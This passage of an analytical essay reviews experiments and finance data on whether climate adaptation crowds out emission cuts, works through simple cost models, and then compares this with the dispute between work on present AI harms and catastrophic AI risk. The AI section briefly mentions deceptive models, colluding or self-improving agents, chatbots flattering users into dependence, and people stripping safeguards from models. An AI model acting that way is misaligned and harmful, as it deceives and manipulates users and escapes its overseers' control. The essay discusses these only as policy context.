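The first experimental result favoured risk salience. In *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) asked one group, but not another, about sea-level rise and how their own community might adapt to it. The first group was then more willing to reduce their personal emissions, for example by flying less, whether or not they believed climate change was real. There were signs that their general support for mitigation had risen too. The result shows that discussing local adaptation can raise willingness to cut emissions, but the questions also reminded people of sea-level rise, and that reminder may have caused the increase.

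Carrico and colleagues controlled for more of this. In their first experiment, everyone read a news article about the same irrigation technology, but different versions presented it as more efficient, as a way to reduce emissions, or as a way to make farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than those who read either of the others. They were also more willing to subsidise the technology, though this is weaker evidence because they had just read that it protected farms from drought.

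Liberals and conservatives did not react this way. A second experiment, on reducing demand for air conditioning in municipal buildings, did not reproduce the result for moderates. An effect in one political group in one of two experiments could well be chance. Carrico and colleagues claimed only partial support for risk salience. They also reported finding nothing to justify the fear that discussing adaptation reduces support for mitigation, and this conclusion is more secure than the first.

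A British experiment in the summer of 2014 looked more closely at people's existing views. All 800 participants read that climate change would bring Britain more extreme storms, heatwaves, droughts and higher sea levels. They then read about either adaptation or mitigation, by either individuals or the government. The researchers measured six things, including belief in climate change, willingness to act and support for mitigation policies. On average, reading about adaptation rather than mitigation made no difference to any of the six.

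The averages concealed a difference between people who were already concerned about the climate and people who were not. Unconcerned people expressed more belief in climate change, and more support for mitigation policies, after reading about adaptation than after reading about mitigation. Among concerned people, the mitigation text tended to get the stronger response. One explanation is that unconcerned people dislike emission restrictions, so they doubt the problem more when someone proposes restrictions as the answer. The pattern was weak compared with the effect of prior concern. No group read only about the danger, so we cannot tell whether the adaptation text raised belief and support among the unconcerned or the mitigation text lowered them.

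The largest increase in support comes from a study in Norway. Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, recruited 513 horticultural farmers and showed some of them a ninety-second video about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. The adaptation version presented cover crops as a way to make a farm more resilient to climate change, and the mitigation version presented them as a way to reduce agriculture's contribution to it. A control group saw no video. Afterwards, 75% of the adaptation group supported a national agreement to cut farm emissions, against 66% of the mitigation group and 54% of the control group. The adaptation group was also more concerned about local effects of climate change, as risk salience predicts.

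The effect is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. On the seven-point scale behind them, the adaptation group averaged 4.92 after the video and the control group 4.47. But before anyone had seen a video, the farmers assigned to the adaptation version averaged 4.8, against 4.5 for the control group. That gap could easily have arisen by chance, but it is about two-thirds the size of the later one, and the main comparison does not subtract it. The effects of the two videos did not differ significantly.

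Byfuglien and colleagues also checked official records to see which farmers applied that autumn for a subsidy for planting cover crops. About 16% did, with almost no difference between the groups, although 49% had said in the survey that they intended to apply. Cover crops serve both mitigation and adaptation, so this is not a direct test of risk compensation, but it does show that stated intentions can be a poor guide to behavior.

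In five experiments across four countries, Urban and colleagues (2021) found that neither adaptation nor mitigation undermined support for the other. According to Byfuglien and colleagues' summary, people who considered adaptation first had more favourable attitudes to mitigation in two of the five experiments. Considering mitigation first had no effect on attitudes to adaptation. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, gave people information about what adaptation would cost. Byfuglien and colleagues also list this study as support for risk salience. A large bill for sea walls would understandably alarm people more than it reassured them, so the study is a poor test of what happens when adaptation sounds easy.

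Some researchers report risk compensation. In *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, Jia, Tian and Liu (2021) surveyed university students in Chongqing before and after they read about new green technologies. In the first of three experiments, with 600 students, perceived climate risk fell after the reading, and Jia and colleagues concluded that the technologies had reassured the students. But the average score fell by 2.42 points among students whose articles did not mention climate change, and by 2.23 among those who read that the technology would help people adapt. The articles' effects depended on whether the researchers had prompted students to think abstractly or concretely, but did not differ significantly overall. No group read about something other than technology, so the fall may have come from taking the same survey twice.

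A few paragraphs about flood defences are unlikely to change support for cutting emissions much in either direction, since even messages designed to increase support have small effects. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested eleven such messages, all proposed by experts, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best raised support for climate policy by 2.6%. None got people to do more of a tedious task that led to tree planting, and several got them to do less. Finding no effect after ten minutes is therefore weak evidence about the effect of hearing about adaptation for ten years.

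### When the money is fixed

In all the experiments so far, people could support adaptation without giving less support to mitigation. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) gave 2,182 people in Germany €10 each to divide between projects that reduce emissions and projects that help Germany adapt, so giving more to one meant giving less to the other. Participants could not keep any of the money, and the researchers turned one in ten of the decisions into real donations.

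Most participants first read a short text about future heatwaves, floods and droughts. Some texts described Germany in the current decade and others described the whole world up to 2100. Each came in a mild and a severe version. Overall, people gave 56% of the money to mitigation. Compared with the mild versions, the severe text about Germany lowered the amount given to mitigation by €0.43, while the severe text about the world raised it by €0.36.

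The severe German text made people see climate change as more dangerous, which is supposed to increase support for mitigation, yet they gave mitigation less money. These findings are compatible because someone who becomes more worried about floods may want the government to spend more on everything but, if the total is fixed, may prefer projects that reduce flooding soon and nearby. Heckenhahn and colleagues required participants to allocate all the money, so they measured the share given to each response, not the overall level of support. All the participants had read about adaptation, so the experiment does not show whether hearing about it makes people complacent.

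The shifts were small, about four percentage points of the total. Still, they expose a weakness in the usual advice that climate campaigners should talk about damage close to home. Doing so may raise concern but also lead people to direct additional money to adaptation.

### Solar geoengineering as a harder test

If any remedy could persuade people that emission cuts are unnecessary, it should be solar geoengineering. It would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere or brightening clouds over the sea. Some people believe it could lower temperatures quickly and fairly cheaply, whereas sea walls and better irrigation deal with only some of the damage from climate change. Geoengineering would still leave the greenhouse gases in the air, along with their chemical effects, and it carries risks of its own. Most of the public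 knows little about it, so researchers can observe people hearing about it more or less for the first time.

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes conflicting early results on geoengineering. Raimi and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for mitigation, and that the size of the reduction depended on how the text described the technology. Fairbrother found no effect on willingness to pay taxes. Merk and colleagues found that German readers became more willing to invest in mitigation. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021), Americans who had learned about geoengineering were more supportive of a proposed national carbon tax. The fear of risk compensation thus has some experimental support for geoengineering, more than it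 has for adaptation.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo suspected that differences in method explained some of the disagreement. They ran their own experiment with 2,284 Americans and hid its focus on climate by mixing in questions about abortion, gene editing and other subjects. One group read about solar geoengineering, one about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and one about racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or one of two other charities. They could also click on a link to a real climate petition. The researchers then asked about a carbon tax and about people's plans to reduce their own emissions, with a bonus designed to reward honest answers.

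| | Read about solar geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to reduce own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

The geoengineering group did not differ significantly from the racism group on any of these measures. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could also rule out that reading about geoengineering changed the chance of donating by 5 percentage points or more, the chance of clicking by 6 or more, or support for a carbon tax by 0.21 points or more. These limits exclude a collapse in support but not a moderate loss. Only about 15% of people donated, so a drop of 4 percentage points would mean losing more than a quarter of the donors.

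The last row of the table shows that people who read about cutting emissions expressed the strongest intention to reduce their own. The increase over the racism group did not meet the strict significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, geoengineering could weaken mitigation without making anyone complacent, because an article about reflecting sunlight might take the place of one about emissions that would have persuaded a few readers to act.

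Other researchers ran a far larger test on Facebook, with about 340,000 people. They compared ordinary climate messages with messages about solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air. The messages about these technologies mostly did not change people's willingness to support a large American environmental charity. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and extreme framing. This is reassuring about neutral information but less so about politics, where some of the people most eager to discuss a cheap technical fix are likely to be extreme messengers.

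Reading a text also differs from bargaining with others over a shared climate. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022), 120 American students played a game in groups of three. Each round, every player received 100 units of money and could invest some of it in mitigation, which reduced the whole group's losses. For the first five rounds, all groups played the same game, and players invested about 48 units on average. In later rounds, some groups could also use geoengineering after seeing how much mitigation the players had paid for. Average investment fell in all the groups, as it usually does in such games, but only to 41 units where geoengineering was available, compared with 33 where it was not.

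The reason probably has little to do with risk salience. Under the rules, whoever wanted the most geoengineering set the level for the whole group, and too much of it was costly. A player who feared that someone else would overdo it could reduce the danger by investing in mitigation first. Most adaptation poses no such threat, since one country's sea wall does not usually harm its neighbours. The game is good evidence that a cheap substitute need not reduce mitigation, but it doesn't show that adaptation would increase it.

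*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) reports a game in which one player in each group, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the "citizens" decided how much to contribute to mitigation. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected citizens to stop and so did not use it, even though using it would have left everyone better off.

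This resembles the early years of climate negotiations, when campaigners kept adaptation off the agenda because they feared how the public would react. The mistaken belief that people will become complacent can do damage even if nobody does. However, the rules of the game made geoengineering worth using, whereas real policymakers have good reasons to hesitate that are unrelated to public resolve.

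### From individuals to governments and firms

The experiments are good evidence against the strong form of Gore's prediction. Reading a short, neutral account of adaptation does not noticeably reduce ordinary people's support for emission cuts, and even reading about solar geoengineering usually doesn't. The evidence that risk salience raises support is weaker. Support rises in some samples and among some groups, but the increases are mostly small, and several could come simply from being reminded of climate change. A reasonable guess is that the average effect of such information is close to zero, and slightly more likely to be positive than negative.

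This matters less for policy than it may seem, because adaptation could displace mitigation without changing anyone's opinion. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) found that Republicans supported adaptation more than mitigation. A politician who relies on their votes could pay for flood defences, oppose limits on emissions and claim to have a climate policy. Those voters would be no more complacent than before, because they already preferred adaptation.

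A finance ministry is also more like the Germans with €10 than the people who could tick "support" for everything. It can expand its budget by borrowing or raising taxes, but a flood creates immediate pressure to spend on preparing for the next one. Officials may fully accept the case for cutting emissions and still delay the cuts for another year.

None of these experiments studied firms. A company that has moved its factories away from the coast has less to lose from rising seas, so it has less reason to support costly emission cuts, however alarmed its managers are. An oil company has a reason to promote adaptation or geoengineering whether or not the public finds either reassuring, because it only needs to give a few legislators an argument for delay. Surveys of the public would miss both effects, which would show up first in lobbying, budgets and legislation.

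## Climate money and the economics of doing both

If adaptation takes money from mitigation, the loss should show up in spending. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, a report from the research organisation Climate Policy Initiative (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026), puts public and private climate finance worldwide at just over $2 trillion in 2024, including both domestic and international spending. Mitigation received $1,907 billion, adaptation $64 billion (about 3% of the total), and projects that serve both $36 billion.

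Their current series starts in 2019, when adaptation received $48 billion out of $1 trillion. Over the next five years, adaptation finance rose by a third, but its share fell from 4.8% to 3.2% because mitigation roughly doubled. The rise was uneven, with adaptation finance reaching about $80 billion in both 2021 and 2022 before dropping to $63 billion in 2023.

A longer series, which the OECD began in 2013, covers only the money that rich countries provide to developing ones or attract from private investors. In 2009 rich countries promised to raise this to $100 billion a year by 2020, and they reached that level in 2022. IISD's *USD 100 billion climate finance goal exceeded* puts the total for 2024 at $136.7 billion. Adaptation's share was a quarter, down from a peak of a third, although the amount going to adaptation was still rising. According to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver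 $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*, $86.9 billion went to mitigation and $15.1 billion to projects that serve both, which leaves about $34.7 billion for adaptation alone.

### How the counting changes the shares

Adaptation's share of climate money depends heavily on whose money one counts. The last row of the table below uses the OECD's figures, and the other rows use figures from Abraham and colleagues.

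| Money counted, 2024 | Total | Adaptation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance | $2,008bn | $64bn | 3% |
| All public finance | $763bn | $60bn | 8% |
| Public finance that crosses borders | $198bn | $41bn | 21% |
| Rich countries to developing ones | $136.7bn | $34.7bn | 25% |

Private investment explains most of the difference. Private investors and households provided more than $1.2 trillion in 2024, but researchers could trace only $3.8 billion of it to adaptation. Investors can earn a return from the electricity a solar farm sells, but usually not from a sea wall. Households spent $332 billion on mitigation, a third of it on electric cars. A family that buys an electric car probably wouldn't have spent the money on flood defences, so counting the car lowers adaptation's share without reducing the money spent on it.

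Growth in private investment can also lower adaptation's share of climate finance without any donor changing its priorities, because private investors mostly prefer mitigation. OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports that the private climate finance that rich countries attracted grew by $7.6 billion in 2024. Total climate finance grew by only $3.9 billion, so finance from other sources must have fallen.

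Definitions push adaptation's measured share down further. Public funders usually count the whole cost of a mitigation project, but only the part of an adaptation project that deals with the climate. If a $100 million road includes $5 million of extra drainage for heavier rain, only the drainage counts as adaptation finance, whereas a $100 million solar farm counts in full. Location also matters, since a desalination plant is adaptation if climate change is drying out the region, but not if the region has plenty of water and demand has simply grown. Little of what firms and households spend on cooling equipment and storm-proofing enters the statistics. Adaptation's real share is therefore probably higher than 3%, though nobody knows by how much.

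The estimates are also unstable. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) put household spending in 2023 at $470 billion, and a year later the organisation put it at $335 billion. The $135 billion difference is more than twice the world's recorded adaptation finance. The China Development Bank alone supplied about $10 billion for adaptation in 2024, roughly 15% of the global total, so a fall of a few billion dollars in adaptation finance may reflect one bank's lending schedule more than a change in policy.

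### The promise to triple adaptation money

Developing countries received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public money from abroad for climate adaptation in 2024, about $1 billion more than the year before, according to UN Environment Programme (UNEP) figures reported in Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). *UNEP’s Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (Watkiss, Butera and colleagues, 2025) had estimated $28 billion for 2022 and $26 billion for 2023, so the amount hardly changed over the three years. UNEP expects developing countries to need about $305 billion a year by 2035.

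At the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, governments set a goal of doubling adaptation finance from its 2019 level to $40 billion by 2025. UNEP thinks they may still have met it, because development banks probably lent much more in 2025. At COP30, the November 2025 conference in Brazil, governments called for tripling adaptation finance by 2035 but did not specify the starting point or who would pay.

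The amount that tripling would deliver depends heavily on the starting point. Three times the lower estimate for 2024 is about $85 billion, while three times the Glasgow goal is $120 billion. UNEP gives the same range and calculates that it would cover 20% to 29% of needs after inflation. Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) reports needs of both $305 billion and $420 billion. The larger figure is apparently the same estimate in 2035 prices, since $120 billion is 29% of $420 billion.

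Governments disagreed over these details at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. African countries tried and failed to put the tripling of adaptation finance on the agenda (Mutsila 2026, *SA’s triple adaptation fails to make COP31 agenda*). Developing countries then asked for a baseline and a timetable, while rich countries proposed no text on adaptation finance at all (Hong 2026, *Parties clash over adaptation finance re*). A later draft kept the pledge but left out the $120 billion figure (Eco-Business, *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*).

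The conference ended without a main political agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Writing for the campaign group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on adaptation money. If they are right, a demand about mitigation blocked an agreement that also dealt with adaptation. The direct loss was probably small, because rich countries had shown little willingness to name a sum.

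Governments did adopt some narrower decisions, such as moving the Adaptation Fund, one of the funds created at Marrakesh, fully under the Paris Agreement (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). But new pledges to the fund came to just $50.2 million, and the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*).

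### Whether donors traded one for the other

There is no sign in the totals that adaptation grew at mitigation's expense. According to Abraham and colleagues, cross-border public finance for adaptation rose from $26 billion in 2019 to $41 billion in 2024. All other cross-border public climate finance, most of it for mitigation, rose from $91 billion to $157 billion. Adaptation's share of the total stayed slightly over a fifth.

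However, the $100 billion promise was increasing total climate finance during those years, and mitigation might have grown even faster if donors had given nothing to adaptation. Eco-Business' *UN report* notes that rich countries' adaptation finance dipped in 2023 even though their total climate finance rose. Mitigation may have displaced adaptation that year, or the dip may reflect whether a few large loans were counted before or after New Year.

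A better test would follow individual donors. For example, it could look at a government that gave more for adaptation abroad because of a flood at home, and check whether it then gave less for mitigation than similar governments did. Researchers have mostly studied which countries receive climate aid, so there is little direct evidence of this kind.

Adaptation may instead take money from ordinary development aid. *Development aid and climate finance* (2015) presents a theoretical model in which donors choose among funding to relieve poverty, reduce emissions and prepare for climate change. Donors promised to provide climate finance on top of development aid, but a flood-resistant road is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. A ministry that relabels a road project as adaptation neither takes money from mitigation nor adds any for adaptation. One that pays for sea walls by closing a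 schools programme does increase adaptation, but at the expense of schools. A study of climate finance alone would miss both the relabelling and the cut to schools.

Adaptation and mitigation are likely to compete more for money as aid budgets shrink. Official development aid fell by 23% in 2025, the steepest annual fall on record. In the least developed countries, adaptation finance had already fallen by 35% in 2024, while mitigation finance fell by 8%, so adaptation seems more vulnerable where public money is scarcest. A single decision can also hurt both. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the World Bank, under pressure from the Trump administration, abandoned its target for 45% of its financing to have climate benefits.

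### Why economists usually treat them as substitutes

Spending figures show where money went, but not whether spending on adaptation makes further mitigation less worthwhile. Most economic models imply that it does, and a small example shows why. Let m be the fraction of warming that society prevents, and a the fraction of the remaining damage that it avoids by adapting. Total cost is then:

cost = 100m² + 100a² + 100(1 − m)(1 − a)

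The first term is the cost of mitigation, and the second is the cost of adaptation. Both are squared because each further step costs more than the last. The third term is the damage that still occurs, which would be 100 if society did nothing.

Without adaptation, a is zero and the cost is 100m² + 100(1 − m). One more unit of mitigation costs 200m and saves 100, so society should increase mitigation until m reaches 0.5, where the total cost is 75.

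With adaptation, one more unit of mitigation saves only 100(1 − a), because adaptation would have prevented some of the damage anyway. The best m is therefore (1 − a)/2, and by the same reasoning the best a is (1 − m)/2. Both conditions hold when m and a are each one third.

| | m | a | Spending on both | Remaining damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
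| Mitigation only | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Adaptation added, mitigation unchanged | 0.5 | 0.25 | 31.3 | 37.5 | 68.8 |
| Both at their best levels | 0.33 | 0.33 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 66.7 |

In this example, adaptation displaces a third of the mitigation, yet the total cost falls from 75 to 66.7, so less mitigation is not always a bad sign. But three quarters of the saving comes from adding adaptation while leaving mitigation unchanged. Reducing mitigation afterwards saves only about another 2. Campaigners who kept adaptation off the agenda would therefore cost society four times as much as those who accepted it but refused any reduction in emission cuts.

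The example can also show the worst case Gore feared, in which people who can adapt stop cutting emissions. The best a is then 0.5 and the total cost is 75, the same as with mitigation alone, so society loses everything it had gained from adaptation. That result depends on the numbers chosen. If adaptation cost twice as much, abandoning mitigation would raise the total to 87.5, above the 75 for mitigation alone.

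When m falls from 0.5 to one third, people on a low-lying island who cannot adapt suffer two thirds of the original damage instead of half. Unless someone compensates them, they are worse off even though society as a whole saves money. The example also assumes a single decision-maker who pays for everything and suffers all the damage. But a real country keeps most of the benefit of its own sea wall and shares the benefit of its emission cuts with everyone else, so it already has too little reason to mitigate, and mitigating even less harms other countries.

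Larger models add economic growth, the build-up of carbon dioxide and the long delay before emission cuts affect temperatures. *AD-DICE* (De Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) added adaptation as a separate choice to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's widely used model of climate and the economy. In this version, warming causes damage and society pays to avoid a fraction of it, much as in the small example, so adaptation and mitigation are substitutes there too. The paper found that adaptation does most to reduce the costs of climate change in the early periods and mitigation does most later.

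Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2010), in *Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage*, also found that society does better with both mitigation and adaptation. In their results, mitigation should start immediately and adaptation somewhat later. This is compatible with the apparently opposite order in AD-DICE, because de Bruin and colleagues were describing when each response reduces costs, not when to pay for it. Emission cuts have to start early because they take decades to work, whereas a city can often wait to build a wall until the danger is closer.

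Bosello and colleagues found that adaptation was clearly preferred if catastrophe was unlikely and decision-makers gave little weight to the future. The balance therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about future people and partly on a guess about unlikely disasters, and better data on the price of sea walls would not settle either one.

### When the displacement disappears

The two responses are substitutes in these models because they reduce the same damage. Suppose instead that each reduces a separate damage of 100:

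cost = 100m² + 100a² + 100(1 − m) + 100(1 − a)

One more unit of mitigation now saves 100 however much society adapts, so the best m is 0.5 with or without adaptation. Some real climate damage is separate in this way. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, which sea walls can't prevent, and cutting emissions doesn't reduce the damage from storms that would have happened without warming. Most climate damage probably lies between the two cases, so adaptation should displace some mitigation, but less than in the first example.

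With a fixed budget, adaptation displaces mitigation again. If the government has only 25 to spend, which is what the best level of mitigation costs here, it should divide the money equally between mitigation and adaptation. Then m falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, even though adaptation does not make mitigation less valuable. The Germans who divided €10 between the two faced this kind of choice, as does an aid ministry with a fixed climate budget.

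Adaptation and mitigation can even become complements if adaptation works only up to a limit. Suppose the sea will do damage of 100 to a hypothetical coast if it rises by more than a metre, and 60 if it rises less. A wall costing 10 would prevent all the damage from the smaller rise but none from the larger one. Emission cuts costing 50 would keep the rise below a metre.

| | Spending | Remaining damage | Total cost |
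|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wall only | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Emission cuts only | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Both | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Neither the wall nor the emission cuts are worth paying for alone, but together they reduce the total cost by 40. With the wall built, the emission cuts save 100 instead of 40, because they also keep the wall useful. This effect does not appear in a model where adaptation always avoids a constant fraction of the damage.

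The pace of climate change can create a similar link. Farmers can breed new crops and cities can replace their drains if the climate changes slowly, but the same work may cost far more, or come too late, if it changes fast. By slowing the change, mitigation can make adaptation cheaper and more effective. But adaptation can make mitigation harder when it uses a lot of energy, as air conditioning and desalination do. If the electricity comes from coal or gas, adapting adds to the emissions that society has to cut.

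Adaptation cannot undo some irreversible damage, such as the loss of a coral reef, so it gives no reason to mitigate less. This does not by itself make adaptation and mitigation complements. Uncertainty strengthens the case for cutting emissions early, because a government can relax its policy if adaptation proves easier than expected, but cannot recover what it loses by wrongly relying on adaptation.

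## How far the AI dispute resembles the climate one

Adaptation and mitigation both respond to climate change, so if the planet stopped warming, coastal towns would eventually need fewer new defences. Work on present AI harms and work on catastrophic AI risk mostly deal with different problems, and solving one can leave the other unsolved. Even if researchers found a reliable way to keep very capable AI under human control, a bank could still use a biased model to turn down loan applicants.

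Preventing an AI catastrophe also hardly lowers the value of preventing discrimination. The AI dispute is therefore closest to the climate cost model with separate damages, in which one response displaces the other only if they share a fixed budget.

### Which AI harms share a cause with catastrophe

Some present harms and catastrophic risks share causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety by the risks they covered. Researchers in both fields studied systems that nobody can interpret, developers who fail to specify what a system should do, weak governance and malicious use. The ethics papers were almost alone in covering people who cannot appeal against an automated decision, algorithms that manage workers, and the unequal environmental burden of AI. AI agents that collude or improve themselves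 appeared almost only in the safety papers.

Ethics and safety researchers may both study opaque systems, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers often ask whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation she can use. Safety researchers more often want to see inside a model so that they can monitor and control it. A bank could give its customers much better explanations without anyone learning how to detect a deceptive model.

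Malicious use is a stronger candidate. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model to make sexual deepfakes exploits the same weakness as someone who wants help with a weapon. Misspecification is another. A chatbot trained to win users' approval may flatter a lonely teenager into depending on it, and the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what people actually want is also central to the fear of losing control.

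Hiring software is often biased because it learned from the decisions of biased employers. Making it more obedient would not help if the employer is content with the results. Job loss is different because it happens when AI works well. Slower development would reduce both job loss and the risk of catastrophe, but better methods of controlling AI might speed up job loss by making it reliable enough to replace more people.

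### Time, benefits, actors and experts

An energy policy researcher pointed out in *Resources* in 2026 that the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some experts expect catastrophic AI risks within several years. The long delay partly separates adaptation from emissions cuts, because many sea walls can be built later. Legislators working on AI face demands for protection against both present harms and catastrophic risks in the same session. That makes competition for their time more likely, and a delay like the nine years between Rio and Marrakesh would do more harm than it did in climate policy.

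The two disputes are more alike in who benefits. A right to appeal against automated loan decisions, like a sea wall, protects the residents of the country that provides it. Preventing an AI catastrophe, like cutting emissions, also protects countries that did nothing to help. Governments therefore have a reason to leave both catastrophe prevention and emissions cuts to others.

Restraint may be harder to argue for with AI, though. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate practitioner, observes that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. This understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which brought electricity and transport to billions of people. But a solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal plant, whereas people who give up a more capable AI system may have no safer way to get what it offers.

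The essay also contrasts the billions of emitters with the handful of AI laboratories and the dozen or two states that matter for now. That should make an AI catastrophe easier to prevent, but the advantage may not last. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Regulators may have only a few firms to watch at the frontier, but many others can match those firms' models within a few years.

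Present harms involve many actors from the start, because any employer, school or fraudster can use AI badly. This is nearly the reverse of the climate case, where one town can protect itself with a wall but preventing climate change takes most of the world. The number of actors can also be misleading. China refused binding climate targets for years, but according to the essay it now installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined.

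The AI dispute differs most from the climate one in expert agreement. Climate scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, and AI safety advocates do not have one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised the 2023 pause letter, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI affects society.

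People who want money for flood defences usually accept that more warming would be worse, which helps explain why surveys find the same people supporting adaptation and mitigation. But many people who work on present AI harms doubt that an AI catastrophe is possible. The Resources writer argues that policymakers need not wait for certainty, borrowing from the economist Martin Weitzman, who held that even an unlikely climate catastrophe justified strong policies. That is a good argument for doing something about catastrophic AI risk, but it is much less helpful to a funder choosing between a disputed catastrophe and a harm that nobody disputes.

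### The fear runs the other way

The more prominent complaint about AI is that work on the larger danger weakens the response to harms people already suffer, which is the reverse of Gore's fear. Risk compensation cannot explain such an effect. A voter may worry less after hearing that a sea wall will hold, but Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI might kill everyone doesn't reassure anyone about biased hiring software. If warnings of extinction hurt work on present harms, they must do so mainly by taking up time, money and attention, or by changing what legislators think a law is for.

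Most of the climate experiments therefore bear on the less prominent AI worry, that fixing visible faults will make people think AI is safe. They suggest the effect would be small. However, someone who reads about flood defences still knows that the sea is rising, while someone who hears that a chatbot has stopped giving offensive answers may conclude that its developers have it under control. The more prominent complaint is that the two kinds of work compete for limited resources. Urban and colleagues came closer to testing this when they asked some people to consider mitigation first, but they did not give participants a fixed budget to divide.

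The more prominent complaint in the AI dispute is that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Its best climate precedent is the neglect of adaptation in the 1990s, while negotiators worked on emission targets. Critics can fairly cite this as a case where a larger, later danger took attention from more immediate damage. The precedent is limited because rich countries also avoided adaptation to escape the cost and liability, and because climate negotiators worked through a single treaty process. AI legislation is spread over many parliaments and agencies, so a crowded agenda in one of them matters less.

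### Air pollution and climate change

Air pollution and climate change may match the AI dispute better than adaptation and mitigation do, because they are two different harms that largely come from one source. A coal-fired power station releases both particles that damage the lungs of people nearby and carbon dioxide that warms the planet for centuries. Air pollution is also a major harm, contributing to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

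In both disputes, whether work on one problem helps with the other depends on the remedy. Closing a power station stops both its particle pollution and its carbon dioxide emissions, while a filter on its chimney can remove most of the particles but leaves the carbon dioxide. Similarly, if a developer keeps a powerful AI model on its own servers, deepfake makers and would-be poisoners both find it harder to strip out the safeguards, while blocking only sexual images of real people protects those people but does nothing about poisons. The broader remedy also has a bigger drawback, because researchers and small firms lose the use of an open model, just as a town loses the electricity from a closed power station.

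Concern about climate change does not seem to have crowded out work on air pollution. Over the past three decades, the share of deaths due to air pollution fell worldwide and in richer countries, though not in poorer ones. That share might have fallen faster without climate policy, and growing industry and traffic could explain the lack of progress in poorer countries. Rich countries had also brought much of their air pollution under control before they began addressing climate change. AI regulators had no such head start on present harms, because warnings of extinction reached the public before most countries had any AI law.

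A government that cares little about the global climate still has a reason to close a coal plant, because doing so makes the local air cleaner. Residents who want a say over what gets built near them may likewise slow AI development, even if they never think about extinction. According to the Resources article, local opposition has halted or delayed roughly $156 billion of potential investment in American data centres, and more than a dozen states have considered moratoria on building them. But if developers build in another state or country instead, local opposition could simply move AI development rather than slow it.

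### Adapting to AI itself

Bernardi and colleagues apply the climate terms "mitigation" and "adaptation" to AI. They liken changing which capabilities developers create, and who gets access to them, to mitigation. They use adaptation to mean reducing the expected harm from capabilities that have already spread.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to the point at which it interrupts the harm. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving them access to its files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to launch (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise the emails, so that the attack fails (defence). It can also keep some false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft does less damage (remedy).

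The table applies their distinction to the three dangers they discuss.

| Danger | Limit what developers build or release | Adapt to AI that has spread |
|---|---|---|
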